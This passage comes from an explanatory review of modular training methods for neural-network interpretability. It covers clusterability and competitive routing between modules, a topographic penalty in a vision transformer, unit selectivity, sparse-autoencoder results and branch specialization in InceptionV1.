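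The large gaps for clusterability training are partly due to how unevenly it divided the classes. In fc3, one module had 86 of the 100 classes and the other three had 4, 8 and 2. Each competing module had between 23 and 28. The more even division is more useful, although the entropy terms encourage it directly.

Competition also worked better in later layers. With routing in fc1, accuracy was 57.16 per cent, compared with 58.80 per cent in a matched network without routing. With routing in fc2 or fc3, accuracy was slightly higher than in the matched networks. Rossigneux and Haroun explain that features in fc1 are still too general, so forcing a choice between modules discards information that many classes need.

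### Modules and the meaning of single units

Both methods could make circuits easier to study without making any unit easier to interpret. For example, a module might handle only dogs while each of its units responds to a mixture of unrelated features, such as ears, grass and collars. Golechha and colleagues counted the parameters in circuits, and Rossigneux and Haroun measured how classes relate to modules, but neither group measured whether units became less polysemantic.

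The closest measurement comes from a vision transformer. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged units on a grid and penalized differences between the weights of neighbours:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}+\alpha\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

The penalty favors placing related units near each other, but it doesn't separate groups by weakening the connections between them. Ranka and colleagues then scored how selective each unit was for particular classes, from 0 for a unit equally active on all of them to 1 for a unit active on only one. The average barely changed, from 0.234 without the penalty to 0.236 with the strongest one.

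The penalty did change the effect of groups of units. For each class, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 most active units and copied their activity from an image of that class into an image of another. This changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units in the ordinary network, and 2.79 times as much in the network with the strongest penalty. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent. A small group of units can therefore gain influence over a class without any of its units becoming more selective.

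The experiment provides only limited evidence about modular training. The 16 units were barely grouped in space, since the average distance between them was only 6 per cent smaller than in the ordinary network. A unit can also be selective for classes and still have more than one meaning. Ranka and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders and found that the number of features active at once fell by 11 per cent, from 1,274 to 1,134. They present this as a possible sign of less superposition, but the fall may be due to the lower accuracy. The autoencoders were also hardly sparse, with more than a thousand features active at once.

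There is even less evidence about convolutional layers. Golechha and colleagues put their modules in fully connected layers, as did Rossigneux and Haroun, who also report good results with a ResNet-18, but again for a fully connected layer. The formula for clusterability would be easy to adapt by replacing each squared weight with the squared size of a grid. Getting useful modules may be harder. The trouble with fc1 suggests that layers with general features are poor places to force a choice between modules, and convolutional layers come even earlier. A photograph can also have a dog in one corner and a car in another, so a convolutional layer would probably need to choose a module separately at each position.

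Rossigneux and Haroun hope to find whole circuits as chains of modules through many layers. In one test with four modules in fc2 and eight in fc3, classes that shared a module in fc2 tended to follow similar routes into fc3, whether or not the network restricted which modules could connect. They judged this by eye from diagrams, and they acknowledge that routing a few layers is not enough to claim they have recovered complete circuits.

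The branches of InceptionV1 are the closest thing to modules in the layers where researchers have traced circuits, but features spread across several branches. Gorton found this in mixed3b with an autoencoder on the whole layer, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* extends the finding to later layers. The 5x5 branch of mixed4d, for instance, specializes in parts of animals, but it typically accounts for only 40 to 60 per cent of each such feature, so studying that branch alone would miss about half of the feature.
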